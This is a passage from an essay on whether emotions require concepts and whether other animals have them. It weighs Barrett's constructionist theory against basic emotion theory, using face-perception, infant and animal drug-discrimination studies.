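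When the Americans heard the words, their piles separated into all six expected groups. The Himba participants' piles changed less, and only the smiling and wide-eyed groups matched the expected ones. Gendron and colleagues found that Americans put 67% of faces in a pile dominated by the same expression, compared with 50% for the Himba. Across both groups, the figure was 54% without the words and 59% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

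The study is therefore stronger evidence about culture than about vocabulary. The Himba participants had words for anger, sadness and disgust, but hearing them did not lead them to sort the scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses into the expected groups. Gendron and colleagues think that people in different cultures may associate an emotion word with different faces. The results for smiles and wide eyes are not clear evidence that people everywhere recognise happiness and fear, because the Himba could have grouped these faces without recognising a specific emotion. Smiles were the only pleasant expressions in the set, and wide eyes suggest high arousal.

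Other studies of small societies have reached conflicting conclusions, and the method seems to matter. Sauter and others reported in 2010 that Himba and British people recognise the same emotions in sounds such as laughs and screams. In *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) asked Himba people to name what they heard in such sounds, without suggesting any emotions, and they did not give the expected names. But if perception and vocabulary are separate, as Sauter argues, free naming measures only people's words. Sorting avoids that objection. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* also reports little evidence of universal recognition, from two studies in northern Tanzania.

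### Infants and unfamiliar faces

Infants have no emotion words, and psychologists test them on faces much as they do on colours, by seeing whether they look longer at something new. In 2001, Kotsoni, de Haan and Johnson did this with a series of faces that blended happiness and fear. They first found the point in the series where infants began to treat a blend as different from the pure expression. Infants who were used to a face on one side of that point then looked longer at a new face from the other side, but not at a new one from the same side.

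Cong, Junge and colleagues (2019), in *Pre-verbal infants perceive emotional facial expressions categorically*, tested 34 seven-month-olds with a new set of blends between happy and fearful faces. Infants who had got used to a fearful face preferred a new face from the happy side of the border but showed no preference for another fearful one. Those who had got used to a happy face showed no preference for a new face from either side, so the evidence for categories comes only from the infants who saw a fearful face first.

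An infant who separates fear from happiness may only be separating unpleasant faces from pleasant ones. Barrett and colleagues made this objection in 2007 and argued that no infant study up to then had shown categories of specific emotions. Angry and sad faces are both unpleasant, but they differ in arousal, so infants could tell them apart by arousal alone. Infants may also stare at fearful faces because they rarely see them. And infants treat toothy and closed-mouth smiles as different, though adults would call both happy, which suggests that infants are sorting faces by the look of the mouth.

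Even if an infant could tell anger from disgust by sight, it would not necessarily understand either category. Understanding fear involves connecting a wide-eyed face with things such as a scream, a threat, or someone about to run away. EG could match one wide-eyed face with another but had apparently lost those connections.

Children seem to make the connections gradually. Lindquist and colleagues, in their paper on dementia, cite research in which two-year-olds treated scowls, pouts, wide eyes and wrinkled noses all as "sad", and children reliably distinguished them only by about seven. Limited vocabulary could explain this, but it less easily explains another finding that Barrett and colleagues mention. Children between two and seven find it much easier to match a face to an emotion word than to another person's face with the same expression. If they formed categories of faces first and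 learned the labels later, you would expect matching two faces to be at least as easy.

### From a face to an emotion

All of this evidence concerns how people perceive emotions in others, which is different from having emotions. LeDoux and Adolphs disagree about what fear is, but on either definition a person could be afraid without being able to recognise fear in a photograph. EG's difficulty with scowls doesn't show that he never got angry. A mouse also wouldn't need to recognise fear in other mice to be afraid of a cat. The experiments therefore bear on premise 1, about where the boundaries between emotions come from, and only indirectly on premise 3, that a creature must apply a concept to its own state.

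Even as evidence about perception, they rely on posed faces and blends of them. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed how people actually move their faces and found that they scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But people also express anger in other ways, and a scowl often means something else, such as concentration. In one study that the 2007 paper describes, 100 people tried to pose five emotions, and observers could identify only 16% of the poses with high agreement.

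Posed faces exaggerate the contrast between emotions, which makes categorical perception easier to find in Maya speakers and infants than it might be in daily life. This should also have helped the Himba, so their failure to sort the faces as expected is more striking. But the people posing were American. Himba people might agree among themselves about the faces that other Himba make when they are angry, and the Himba study would have missed that agreement.

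Forced choice is a problem for the experiments in Papua New Guinea and for the first satiation experiment, where the experimenters told students what emotion to look for. The free sorts avoid it, and so in one sense does the Maya matching task, since nobody had to choose between emotion words. But the experimenters in that task had already decided that anger and disgust were the two ends of the series, and that the border lay where one began to outweigh the other.

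### Where the comparison with colour breaks down

The results for faces and colours are alike in several ways. English speakers can tell apart the two blues that Russian names separately, and Maya speakers can tell apart blends of anger and disgust. For both faces and colours, occupying people with a verbal task can remove their advantage in telling apart items from different categories. Infants seem to make some divisions before they can speak. Semantic dementia also has similar effects on both. Rogers, Graham and Patterson (2015), in *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming*, found that patients who had trouble grouping colours still perceived and remembered red, green and blue normally, much as EG, FZ and CP could still separate pleasant faces from unpleasant ones. So premise 1 looks wrong about expressions as well. People can tell two expressions apart without separate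 words for them, though learning seems to affect which expressions they group together as anger or fear.

The evidence about emotion is weaker, mainly because researchers have no agreed scale for faces. Colour researchers can space their colours by just noticeable differences. When Garside and colleagues suspected that their colour map was uneven, they could test this against the monkeys' errors, because they had sampled hues from the whole circle without first deciding where the categories were. A series of faces blended from anger to disgust, however, starts from two expressions that someone chose because they were supposed to show different emotions. To run a comparable test, researchers would need faces that vary in even steps and that nobody had selected by emotion. They would also need to find out what the people in the photographs were feeling, a problem that doesn't arise with colours.

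## The theory that emotions require concepts, and what it implies for animals

Premise 3 is that a creature has an emotion only if it applies an emotion concept to its own state. This sounds odd at first, because fear often seems to come before any thought. Barrett's theory of constructed emotion makes the premise more plausible by treating emotion as one result of something the brain does all the time.

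### How a brain makes an episode of fear

In *What is An Emotion?*, Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett (2019) discuss a woman who spots a threatening figure on a dark street. She speeds up and keeps walking fast for several minutes after the encounter ends.

On Barrett's account, the woman's brain receives signals from her eyes and ears and from inside her body, but has no direct access to what caused them. A pounding heart could be due to a threat, a steep hill or too much coffee. The brain deals with this ambiguity by predicting. It reassembles parts of past events that resemble the present one, perhaps times when she was in danger or read about someone who was. From these it forms several possible plans, each including the movements to make next, the changes in heart rate and breathing that those movements will need, and the sensations that should follow.

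The brain then checks these predictions against incoming signals. The plan that fits best controls what the woman does and becomes what she experiences. If the figure turns out to be a neighbour, the predictions were wrong, and the error changes what her brain predicts next time.

Barrett calls the brain's representation of such a group of similar events a concept. The brain builds the concept for the situation at hand, and the woman needn't be aware of it. If the events were past episodes of fear, the present event becomes an episode of fear too. If her brain had grouped the same pounding heart with memories of climbing hills, she would have felt exertion.

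In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida (2024) think that the brain prepares an action first and that the emotional experience arises from this preparation. They reject the usual order of events, in which a person sees a threat, feels afraid and therefore runs.

The theory also has to explain where the first episodes of fear come from. Barrett says children learn them from other people. If a parent tells a girl that she is afraid when she cries, clings, hides or hits someone, she learns to treat these as the same kind of thing, although they look different.

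Like weeds, the events in an emotion concept need not be physically alike. Barrett and Lida write that a person may scowl, cry, freeze or even laugh in anger, and that being angry may be pleasant. The episodes share something more abstract, such as the goal of removing an obstacle, and what they share can change from one situation to the next. They therefore regard the typical case of fear as a fiction, like the average American household of 2020, which had 2.53 members.

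### Seven systems in every mammal

The main rival is basic emotion theory, which holds that a few emotions are distinct evolved mechanisms, so nobody has to construct them. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued that all mammals have seven, which he called SEEKING, FEAR, RAGE, CARE, LUST, PANIC and PLAY. He used capitals to show that he was naming brain systems, which might not match the English words exactly.

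According to Birch, Panksepp located these systems in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, and gave a special role to a region there called the periaqueductal grey. He expected electrical stimulation of each system to produce its characteristic behaviour. The New Inquiry describes a peaceful cat that leapt at Panksepp's head, hissing and spitting, when he switched on a current in its brain. It calmed down as soon as he switched the current off, and people could pet it safely. People stimulated in the corresponding part of the brain reported intense rage.

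Panksepp thought that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, represents these emotions a second time, which allows them to inform learning and memory. But he held that an animal can feel them without this step. He also thought that the circuits behind rough-and-tumble play in rats and children have a common evolutionary origin. He was agnostic about birds, reptiles and fish. All vertebrates have a periaqueductal grey, but Birch reports that nobody has taken up the invasive experiments needed to find out whether it contains similar circuits in these animals.

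If Panksepp was right, a mouse that freezes at the smell of a cat can be afraid without any concept of fear. Mendl, Neville and Paul (2022), in *Bridging the Gap*, explain that this view encourages researchers to use human emotion words for other mammals, because if other mammals have the system that generates fear in people, it should generate a similar state in them. An animal may have that state without feeling it, though *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, a 2025 review, notes that Panksepp believed many animals do feel it.

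### Why the evidence has not decided between them

Neither differences nor similarities between cultures settle the dispute between Barrett and theorists such as Panksepp and Ekman. Danish speakers have the word "hygge" for the cosiness of eating or drinking with friends or family, and English has no equivalent. Such differences seem to favour Barrett, but Panksepp and Ekman claim only that some emotions are basic, and others could be blends. The philosopher Jesse Prinz has suggested that contempt mixes anger with disgust. Cultures may also have different rules about when a person should hide fear. Similarities could have another explanation too, because people everywhere face threats and might all find it useful to construct a concept of fear.

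Barrett's supporters also point to differences in emotional skill. Some people can say only that they feel bad, while others can tell whether they are anxious, weary or jaded. Barrett calls the second group "sommeliers of emotion" and thinks their finer concepts give them different experiences, as a wine expert's training changes how wine tastes. Birch considers this some of the most persuasive evidence for Barrett's theory, but points out that basic emotion theory can explain it too, since the experts may be better at picking out the basic emotions in a blend.

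Birch thinks the best evidence for basic emotions comes from circuits in animal brains, mostly in rats. Barrett and other critics doubt that separate circuits for PLAY and PANIC exist. They accept the circuits for freezing but don't think they are enough for an experience of fear. LeDoux, whose laboratory did much of the work on freezing, doesn't think the circuit amounts to fear either. Barrett and Lida add that a rat defends itself against a cat with one circuit and against a dominant rat with another, so the circuits don't line up neatly with emotion words.

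More recordings from rats are unlikely to settle this argument. Panksepp thought that activity below the cortex is enough for a feeling, whereas his critics think the cortex has to represent that activity again. Researchers don't know which brain processes produce conscious experience in general, and they would need to know this to choose between the two views.

Both theories are also very flexible. Barrett and Lida ask how much variation their opponents' theory can accommodate before it fails. One could ask the same of their own theory, since they write that it is consistent with the existing evidence, including findings that support their opponents, and predicts most of it. They propose studying each person in many situations and looking for patterns without choosing the emotion categories beforehand. That might reveal how much instances of anger vary, but it would not show whether a creature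 without the concept can be angry.

### Do Barrett and Ekman disagree?

Part of the dispute may rest on a misunderstanding. In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, Steven Byrnes argues that each of them is mostly attacking a position more extreme than the one the other holds. Barrett attacks the view that every everyday emotion concept corresponds to one inborn programme of behaviour, which researchers can refute just by showing that expressions and situations don't match perfectly. Ekman attacks the view that facial expressions are purely social conventions, which they can refute just by showing that expressions match situations better than chance. The truth lies between these two views, so both sides can find supporting evidence in remote communities.

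Byrnes thinks that Ekman is mainly describing inborn behaviours, such as the involuntary smile that also tightens the muscles around the eyes. These behaviours depend on the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain. Barrett is describing concepts that people learn and store mostly in the cortex. Both exist, and people could share the same inborn behaviours but group them under different concepts.

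Byrnes compares this with anatomy. One Amazonian language has a word for the bump that the thumb muscles make on the palm. Most English speakers don't know a word for it, but their hands still have the bump. Byrnes finds Barrett's writing about emotions annoying because it keeps changing the subject to concepts of emotions, like a textbook about hands that keeps changing the subject to concepts of hands.

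He also suggests she might reply that learning a new word for part of the hand doesn't change the hand, whereas someone who has learned to expect sleepiness after a death in the family may become sleepy when it happens. Emotion concepts can therefore change the states they describe. This is a good reason to study concepts along with the body, at least in humans. But it supports only the claim that concepts influence emotions, not premise 3, which is that emotions require concepts.

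Barrett doesn't accept that she and her opponents are talking about different things. She told Byrnes that his description of the view she opposes was a caricature, and that she would reject weaker versions too. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger similarly proposed in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* that basic emotion theory explains states of the body and Barrett's theory explains feelings. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) responded in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion: More Than a Feeling*. Barrett had already told Adolphs that people often misread her theory as being only about conscious experience. She means it to explain the whole state, including changes in the body and the preparation of actions.

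### The route to human uniqueness

Premise 4 is that other animals lack the concepts they would need to have emotions. Birch's reconstruction of Barrett's reasoning for this premise differs from the simplest argument, which would be that concepts need words and mice have none.

Birch starts with how little the instances of fear have in common. A person may run from a bear, hesitate before going on stage to tell jokes, or freeze on seeing an email headed "Your job application". Red things affect the receptors in the eye in related ways, but there is no receptor for fear, and the three people behave differently. According to Birch, Barrett's theory is that their significance in social life unites these cases. Each person perceives a threat, is highly aroused and feels bad, and people in that state normally become vigilant or try to escape. "Normally" here refers to what a community considers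 an appropriate response. To acquire the concept of fear, a creature would have to notice a very abstract similarity and belong to a group with social norms.

Language helps people learn these concepts. Adults use the word "money" for a coin, a banknote, a plastic card and a number on a screen, so children learn to group these things although they look nothing alike. It is hard to imagine how anyone could learn what money is without that help, and Barrett thinks the same is true of fear. She accepts that chimpanzees can form some abstract categories, but writes that "only we have the wiring to compute abstractions of this magnitude". If she is right about that and about premise 3, only humans have emotions.

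Barrett's own texts support most of this reconstruction. She and Lida write that all animals, and even bacteria, form categories. How abstract those categories can be depends on the brain. They describe words as especially useful for learning abstract categories, which is a weaker claim than calling them necessary. They point out that the areas of cortex that combine different kinds of information are larger in humans than in other apes, and suggest that this may allow greater abstraction.

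However, Birch builds social norms into the concept of fear itself, which Barrett doesn't always do. When she and Lida compare a freezing fly, a running rat and a gasping human, they doubt that the fly can represent the goal of protecting itself from a threat. In a passage from her 2017 book that Byrnes quotes, Barrett lists the social requirement separately, as the last of three ingredients for emotion: interoception, emotion concepts, and the ability to pass those concepts on to the next generation. An animal might conceivably have a concept of threat without any view about how others ought to respond to one.

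Barrett also claims less than the word "emotionless" suggests. She told Adolphs that to experience emotions *like a human*, an animal must make emotion concepts as a human does. That leaves open whether it could have emotions of its own, built from concepts that humans lack.

In the same dialogue, she says that a brain reassembling past escapes from a predator is constructing a concept for evading a predator, "which we call 'fear'". A rat that has escaped from several cats could presumably do that. She even credits a fruit fly with a concept when it walks faster after meeting a threat, though probably one based on physical similarities. So on her own account, animals have concepts, and premise 4 is true only if a concept must reach a certain level of abstraction to count as an emotion concept. That level is hard to identify. A rat that groups the smell of a cat with the sight of one has gone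 beyond a single physical feature, but is still far from grouping either with an email about a job.

### Could a macaque, a crow or a bee form the concept?

Eliza Bliss-Moreau, who also defends a constructionist theory, is more optimistic about animals. Birch reports that in *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion*, she suggests investigating macaques and the crow family because of their capacity for abstraction. He adds bees, which succeed at tasks that people solve by recognising whether things are the same or different. But bees probably do this with simple neural mechanisms, so success at an abstract task may not require anything like a human concept. As Bliss-Moreau acknowledges, abstraction alone also wouldn't be enough for having emotion concepts if those concepts involve social norms.

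Evidence about apes and monkeys is suggestive at best. Van Heijst and colleagues describe a study in which chimpanzees, without training, matched emotional videos to pictures of other chimpanzees' faces according to whether both were positive or negative. That requires a grasp of valence, but not of fear or anger. An earlier study suggested that capuchin monkeys have a sense of fairness. This would be relevant to norms, but less directly to emotion concepts, because a monkey could object to unequal treatment without a concept of its own anger.

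A better test would use threats that look, sound and smell different and call for different responses. If an animal learned something about one threat and applied it to the others, but not to equally exciting things that were harmless, it would be treating the threats as a single kind. Researchers would then have to rule out that it was responding only to feeling bad and being aroused.

Even success might not satisfy Barrett's requirement that animals share their concepts. In the colour experiments, the researchers detected no categories that the macaques shared, though one macaque seemed to have a category of its own. A macaque might likewise group its encounters with snakes and rivals in a way that no other macaque does. This private concept wouldn't be enough for an emotion by Barrett's list of ingredients, but it is unclear why the monkey's state should depend on whether other macaques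 group things the same way.

Birch doesn't think this line of research can show that animals in general have emotions. He doubts that even great apes have the relevant abilities. He also points out that if the research succeeded, it would support emotions in only a few clever species, so people would still be wrong about most of the animals they consider afraid.

### A finding or a definition?

Suppose researchers proved that a mouse had no concept of fear, but the smell of a cat still made its heart race, stopped it eating and kept it away from that corner of the cage for a week. Adolphs would say the mouse was afraid, because he defines an emotion by what it does. Kret, Massen and de Waal (2022), in *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear*, would also say it had an emotion, because they hold that emotions can exist without feelings, which they define as the cognitive interpretation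 of emotions. On Barrett's theory, the mouse had no fear of its own. As in the disagreement between Adolphs and LeDoux, no further measurement of the mouse would settle who was right.

Barrett comes close to saying this herself. She told Adolphs that what scientists learn about emotion from any experiment depends on how they defined emotion. She was criticising people who call a circuit for freezing a fear circuit, but the point applies equally to premise 3. She also said she had never claimed that her use of the word "fear" was objectively right.

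Researchers can test some parts of Barrett's theory, such as whether teaching people finer emotion concepts changes how their bodies react, or whether the brain prepares an action before a feeling begins. But even if both turned out as she expects, a creature without the concept could still have the emotion, just as someone who can't identify the separate notes in a wine still tastes the wine.

Adolphs's definition has problems too. He compares emotions to the heart, whose function is to pump blood whatever anyone thinks about it. Barrett replies that a lung specialist might say the heart's function is to deliver oxygen, and a hormone specialist might say it is to deliver hormones. Adolphs answers that evolution determines which functions are relevant, but concedes that he doesn't know how to pick the correct one. So neither side chooses its definition arbitrarily, but both still have to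 judge which similarities matter.

Byrnes would leave the argument about the word until last. In the discussion below his essay, he uses a made-up term, "florp", for the current state of a creature's hormones and the relevant cell groups in its hypothalamus and brainstem. Mice and babies have a florp whether or not they have emotion concepts, and it affects what they do next. "Fear" could then mean a cluster of such states, together with the circumstances that affect them. Barrett wouldn't use the word that way, but Byrnes thinks this usage is at least as close to ordinary English as hers.

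Premise 3 is therefore partly a stipulation. Anyone who accepts Barrett's definition and her view of animal minds should conclude that mice lack emotions in her sense. That conclusion is about the concepts mice have, and it doesn't refute someone who calls a mouse afraid in Byrnes's or Adolphs's sense of "fear".

### Afraid from whose perspective?

Barrett takes the same view of the frightened mouse as of the growling dog. In a sentence from 2022 that Birch quotes, she describes an animal's fearful state as "real for human observers, but not necessarily for the creature itself". In her view, people aren't wrong to call the mouse afraid, as long as they follow their community's standards for using the word.

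Unlike a weed, a mouse may have a point of view. In a draft of his paper from 2023, Birch turned this into a dilemma. He assumed that fear is by nature something its subject feels, and asked whether a mouse that is afraid from our perspective feels fear.

If it doesn't, Birch argued, the mouse isn't afraid. At most, it is in a state that works like fear but lacks an essential part of it.

If the mouse does feel fear, and its fear depends on our perspective, then human interpretation must somehow give the mouse that feeling. In people, fear depends on what happens in the frightened person's own brain. If you think that I am afraid, your opinion may frighten me, but then it is only a cause of my fear. A defender of Barrett would have to say that a mouse's feelings consist partly in what human observers think, though a human's feelings don't. Birch saw no reason to believe in such a deep difference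 between people and other animals.

Barrett could reject Birch's starting assumption, since she told Adolphs that an emotional episode may or may not include awareness of being in that emotional state. The published version of Birch's paper replaces the dilemma with the example of the filmed mouse, which doesn't depend on the assumption. Barrett's view seems to imply that the mouse was afraid from the scientist's perspective only because the scientist later watched the footage. Since watching it changed nothing for the mouse, Birch concludes that fear of this sort is an emotion only in a very thin sense. He thinks it would be simpler to say that observers *ascribe* fear, and that whether the mouse has it depends on the mouse.

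Barrett and Lida's chapter suggests how Barrett might answer Birch, though it isn't a reply to him. They say that emotions exist only from the perspective of a brain that can categorise, and that it is a mistake to look for facts about fear that don't depend on a perceiver. They also ask whose brain the state of fear is in when a human watches a fly or a rat, and hint that it isn't the animal's. This amounts to accepting the first half of the dilemma, in which the mouse has no feeling of fear. But if the state is in the observer's brain, it is hard to see why anyone should call it the *mouse's* fear, so the answer seems to concede Birch's point.

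Barrett has a stronger argument in the dialogue with Adolphs. She imagines that she sees a freezing animal as confused and vigilant while he sees it as afraid, and asks who is right. She thinks no measurement would decide. Byrnes's discussion suggests a partial answer. If one person says that a dog is angry and another says that it is happy, neither would normally accept that both are right, because each is making a claim about the dog that helps to predict whether it will bite. Some disagreements about animals can be settled by testing such predictions. Others may not be, if "afraid" and "vigilant" predict the same behaviour, but then the words may be too vague.

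Birch would rather amend the theory so that emotion concepts don't have to be so abstract, which would make it plausible that many animals have them.

### Interests without emotions

Birch argues that even if animals had no emotions, it would matter no less how people treat them, because their morally significant interests come from their capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. He finds support for this in three very different ethical theories.

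Classical utilitarians judge actions by how much pleasure and pain they produce, broadly understood as any experience that feels good or bad. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who develops Kant's ethics, holds that we must treat sentient beings as ends in themselves and never merely as means. She thinks animals value things, in the morally relevant sense, through experiences that feel good or bad to them. Martha Nussbaum, whose capability view asks whether a creature can flourish in its own way, holds that only beings with "a felt orientation towards what is seen as good" can suffer injustice. On her view, a gardener who frustrates a plant's growth doesn't wrong the plant. None of these philosophers requires the animal to have a concept of its state.

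Birch's argument still depends on animals having such experiences. In her 2017 book, Barrett says she is on "pretty safe ground" in thinking that mammals regulate their bodies by interoception, and she is also fairly confident that animals experience affect (quoted in Bownds, 2020, *The emotions of animals*). In a 2017 commentary on Bliss-Moreau's paper, the philosopher Marco Viola objects that inferring valence from an animal's behaviour is as risky as inferring fear.

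Birch describes "raw, uninterpreted valence", which exists before any concept is applied to it. This fits an earlier version of Barrett's theory, which treated affect as the raw material that concepts turn into emotions. But Barrett and Lida now say that valence is itself an abstract feature, which the brain computes while making sense of its signals, so valence may never be raw. Animals can still have it on this version, since Barrett and Lida think that all animal brains make sense of signals by forming categories, and that valence comes from regulating the body. Birch needs only the claim that an experience can feel bad without an *emotion* concept, and the newer version doesn't rule that out.

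Such experiences might still seem to count for less because they are less rich, but Birch replies that richness can mean several things. Having few concepts limits how finely an animal can categorise its experiences, but it might still notice tiny changes for better or worse, as a person can notice that a smell has changed without being able to name it. It might also have several good and bad experiences at once, or feel them more intensely than people do. Intensity probably matters most to a utilitarian, and nobody knows how to measure it in other species.

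Emotion categories would still be useful to people who look after animals. A frightened animal and a bored one both feel bad, but the first might need somewhere to hide and the second something to do. If we can't tell which human words apply, we may not know how to help. But Birch sees no reason to think an animal's suffering matters more because one of those words describes it.

The conclusion changes if we add a demanding theory of consciousness, such as a higher-order theory, on which a state is conscious only if the creature in some way represents itself as being in that state. If few animals can do this, few have experiences that feel bad, and the argument from valence no longer applies to the rest. But their exclusion would then follow from the theory of consciousness, not the theory of emotion. Combining the two kinds of theory also need not exclude so many animals. LeDoux holds both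 a constructionist theory of emotion and a higher-order theory of consciousness, yet allows that probably all mammals, and perhaps other vertebrates, have a simpler form of consciousness that doesn't involve concepts.

In *The question of animal emotions*, De Waal and Andrews mention emotions and felt experiences together as evidence of sentience when they discuss whether Britain should ban boiling live lobsters. On Birch's view, one can occur without the other, so campaigners for a ban would need evidence that boiling feels bad to a lobster, but not that the lobster is afraid.

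## Whether emotion concepts resemble money, colour or smell

Even if emotions require concepts, as Barrett holds, other animals could have emotions if the concepts are simple enough. Whether they are simple enough depends on what the members of a category such as fear have in common. Birch explores this by comparing emotion concepts with concepts of money, colour and smell.

The different forms of money share only people's agreement to accept them as payment. An animal might learn to swap coins for food, but without words it would have no reason to group coins with a number on a screen. If fear is like money, as Barrett thinks, most animals are unlikely to form the concept of fear.

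Red things have related effects on receptors in the eye. Birch imagines a creature with a fear receptor and an anger receptor, which work like taste buds. It would easily form a concept of whatever set off each receptor, without anyone teaching it the words. If fear were like red, we could expect any animal with the right receptors to have the concept. But people have no fear receptor, so this model doesn't fit them.

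Smell falls between money and colour. Things that smell of citrus have something in common, since otherwise perfumers couldn't do their job. But it's hard to say what, because similar molecules can smell very different and unrelated ones can smell alike. Several blends may also produce much the same smell. Training gives perfumers finer concepts than novices have, and they notice things in a scent that novices miss. An animal can learn categories of smell without words, and may be better at it than we are, but its categories needn't match ours. Birch thinks dogs may well have a concept of vanilla or lavender, but only if it captures a similarity that matters to dogs.

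### Birch's amended theory

Birch suggests that emotion concepts are more like "citrus" than "money". He keeps Barrett's claim that emotions require concepts but drops her claim that instances of fear have only abstract, social similarities. In his version, which he calls grounded constructionism, the brain first recognises from the inside that similar neural circuits are active on different occasions. The concepts "fear", "anger", "panic" and "lust" then pick out some of these similarities.

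Birch comes close to Panksepp in accepting that episodes of fear may involve similar circuits below the cortex. But Panksepp thought these circuits could produce an emotion by themselves, whereas Birch thinks the concept still shapes how the emotion feels. Birch also thinks there are many real patterns, that people have concepts for only a few of them, and that social life may influence which ones they notice. He considers it outlandish to explain every smell as a mixture of five to seven basic odours, and wouldn't explain emotions that way either. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino has brought the basic-emotion view closer to Birch's by arguing that a basic emotion may depend on several alternative neural mechanisms.

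Birch's main reason for the change is that it keeps Barrett's explanation of why people with finer emotion concepts have different experiences, without requiring animals to grasp something as abstract as money. He also argues that the evidence doesn't require the more abstract version. These are reasons to prefer his version, but they aren't evidence that the patterns exist. Birch concedes that researchers haven't been able to identify these patterns from outside, for example with brain scans. He expects this to remain difficult, because the pattern behind fear may consist of activity in any of several circuits.

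### Real similarities that people select

Birch likens his view to the "promiscuous realism" of the philosopher John Dupré, who argued in a 1993 book that nature has many real divisions, which cut across one another. Oaks, for instance, belong with pines as trees but with daisies by descent. Dupré was writing about classification in science, and Birch applies a similar idea to how a single brain sorts its own signals.

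In the 1980s, the philosopher David Hilbert defended a related view of colour, which he called "anthropocentric realism". He identifies a surface's colour with the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. Human eyes have only three types of cone, so they miss many differences in how surfaces reflect light. Two green shirts can match in daylight but not under shop lights, because they reflect light differently. Without reference to human vision, there would be no reason to group the two shirts together, but each would reflect light as it does even if there were no people.

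On Hilbert's view, human vision explains why we group certain surfaces together as green, but the way a leaf reflects light doesn't depend on human vision.

If Birch is right, the bodily and neural pattern that people call fear is like the green of the leaf. A mouse that smells a cat either has this pattern or doesn't, whether or not a scientist watches the film. But Birch is a constructionist, so he also requires the mouse to have a concept that picks out the pattern. The concept would be the mouse's own, and might cover more or less than the human one. Birch sees no strong reason to expect other animals to have the same emotion concepts as people, and he warns against inferring human-like emotions from their behaviour.

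### Teaching rats to sort their own states

One difficulty with Birch's scattered patterns is that if fear can be any of several circuits, failing to find a common one never counts against the theory. A list of real things also isn't necessarily a pattern. Coins, banknotes and plastic cards are all real, but it takes an agreement to make them all money. Blends that smell of citrus belong together because they produce similar sensations, so someone who knows the smell from one blend can recognise it in another.

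An animal could provide similar evidence about emotions if it learned a response to one inner state and then, without further training, gave the same response to another. Drug-discrimination experiments test this. An animal learns to press one lever after receiving a drug and to do something else after an injection without the drug. The experimenters then put the animal in a new state and watch which response it makes.

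The usual drug for inducing anxiety is pentylenetetrazol, which blocks receptors for GABA, a chemical that quietens nerve cells. It causes seizures at high doses and makes people anxious at lower doses. Puaud, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Internal States to Guide Behavior*, injected 12 rats with either this drug or salt water 20 minutes before each session. The injection determined which lever was correct, and ten presses on that lever produced a food pellet. Each session began with about 30 seconds in which neither lever produced food, because the first pellet would have shown the rat which lever was correct. The researchers scored only the presses a rat made before its first pellet.

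Other rats could rely on a light above the correct lever, or on injections of isoproterenol, which makes the heart beat faster by acting outside the brain. All three groups learned about equally well. After 44 sessions, the rats with pentylenetetrazol and those with the light were making about 70% of these early presses on the correct lever. The researchers had stopped the isoproterenol after 18 sessions because of a suspected side effect, and the rats that had relied on it fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. A rat can therefore use a change in its own body about as well as a light.

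Puaud and colleagues also examined the insula, a region of cortex that processes signals from the body. At the back of the insula, the drug increased a marker of recent changes in nerve cells even in rats that had never done the task. At the front, the marker increased only in trained rats given the drug before the final test. Trained rats given salt water instead showed no increase there, even though they chose equally well at first. Puaud and colleagues suggest that the rats may have been telling a striking state from an unremarkable one, rather than two definite states from each other. The front of the insula is also active when people attend to their bodies, which hints at a parallel but doesn't show that the rats were aware of anything.

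Neither lever delivered food during this 12-minute test. In the second half, the rats given salt water shifted towards the lever they had learned to press after the drug. They may have become frustrated when no food came, and frustration may have resembled the drug's effects. But the salt water may also have given too faint a signal to keep them on the correct lever.

### From the drug to real threats

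In *A behavioural and pharmacological evaluation of the discriminative stimulus induced by pentylenetetrazole* (1993), Fry and Carey tested whether a threat has effects like the drug's, using pigs that had learned to recognise those effects. They taught the pigs, away from the levers, that a tone came before a mild electric shock. When the pigs later heard the tone without receiving the drug, they responded as if they had received it. The anti-anxiety drug diazepam (Valium) blocked this response.

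Carey and Fry (1995), in *Evaluation of animal welfare by the self-expression of an anxiety state*, tried the method on situations that pigs meet on farms and in slaughterhouses. They trained four young male pigs, which had to press a lever 20 times for each portion of food. Only one lever gave food after the drug, while both did after salt water, provided the pig alternated between them. During the tests, pigs could earn food from either lever, so the tests did not train them to treat a new situation like the drug. The table gives the number of pigs that reliably favoured the drug lever.

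| Situation | Pigs that favoured the drug lever |
|---|---:|
| Smooth wooden floor instead of wire mesh | 3 of 4 |
| Rubber ball in the food bowl | 2 of 3 |
| Chamber cooled to 5°C | 2 of 4 |
| Encounter with two strange pigs | 2 of 4 |
| Smell of a freshly killed pig | 2 of 4 |
| Urine from a sow in heat | 2 of 4 |
| Glandular secretion from a strange boar | 1 of 3 |
| Twenty-minute ride in a trailer | 1 of 3 |
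| Recording of a barking dog | 1 of 3 |
| Smell of thymol | 0 of 4 |

Dimmer light and a recording of ordinary barn noise also had no effect. The barking dog made all three pigs stop pressing, and only one started again during the session. A recording of a squealing pig made two of the three stop. The method may therefore fail when an animal is most frightened, because the animal must be calm enough to press a lever.

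Anxiety isn't the only possible explanation for the pigs' reactions, though they were plainly not random. To alternate, a pig has to keep track of which lever it pressed last. A distracted pig might have lost track and switched to the simpler rule of staying with one lever, which it had learned to do only on the drug lever. A ball in the food bowl would be distracting even if it caused no anxiety. The statistical test compared numbers of presses, but pigs pressed the same lever many times in a row, so a few choices could look like a lot of evidence.

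Experiments with rats avoid the problem of alternation because each injection has its own lever. In *Defeat engenders pentylenetetrazole-appropriate responding in rats*, Vivian and colleagues (1994) placed trained rats with an aggressive rat that defeated them, then injected the defeated rats with salt water. The rats should have chosen the salt-water lever, but 15 of the 25 chose the drug lever more than 80% of the time. Midazolam, an anti-anxiety drug in the same family as diazepam, weakened this effect. When a wire-mesh cage protected the rats from the aggressor, 15 of 25 still chose the drug lever more than half the time, though this is a much lower threshold.

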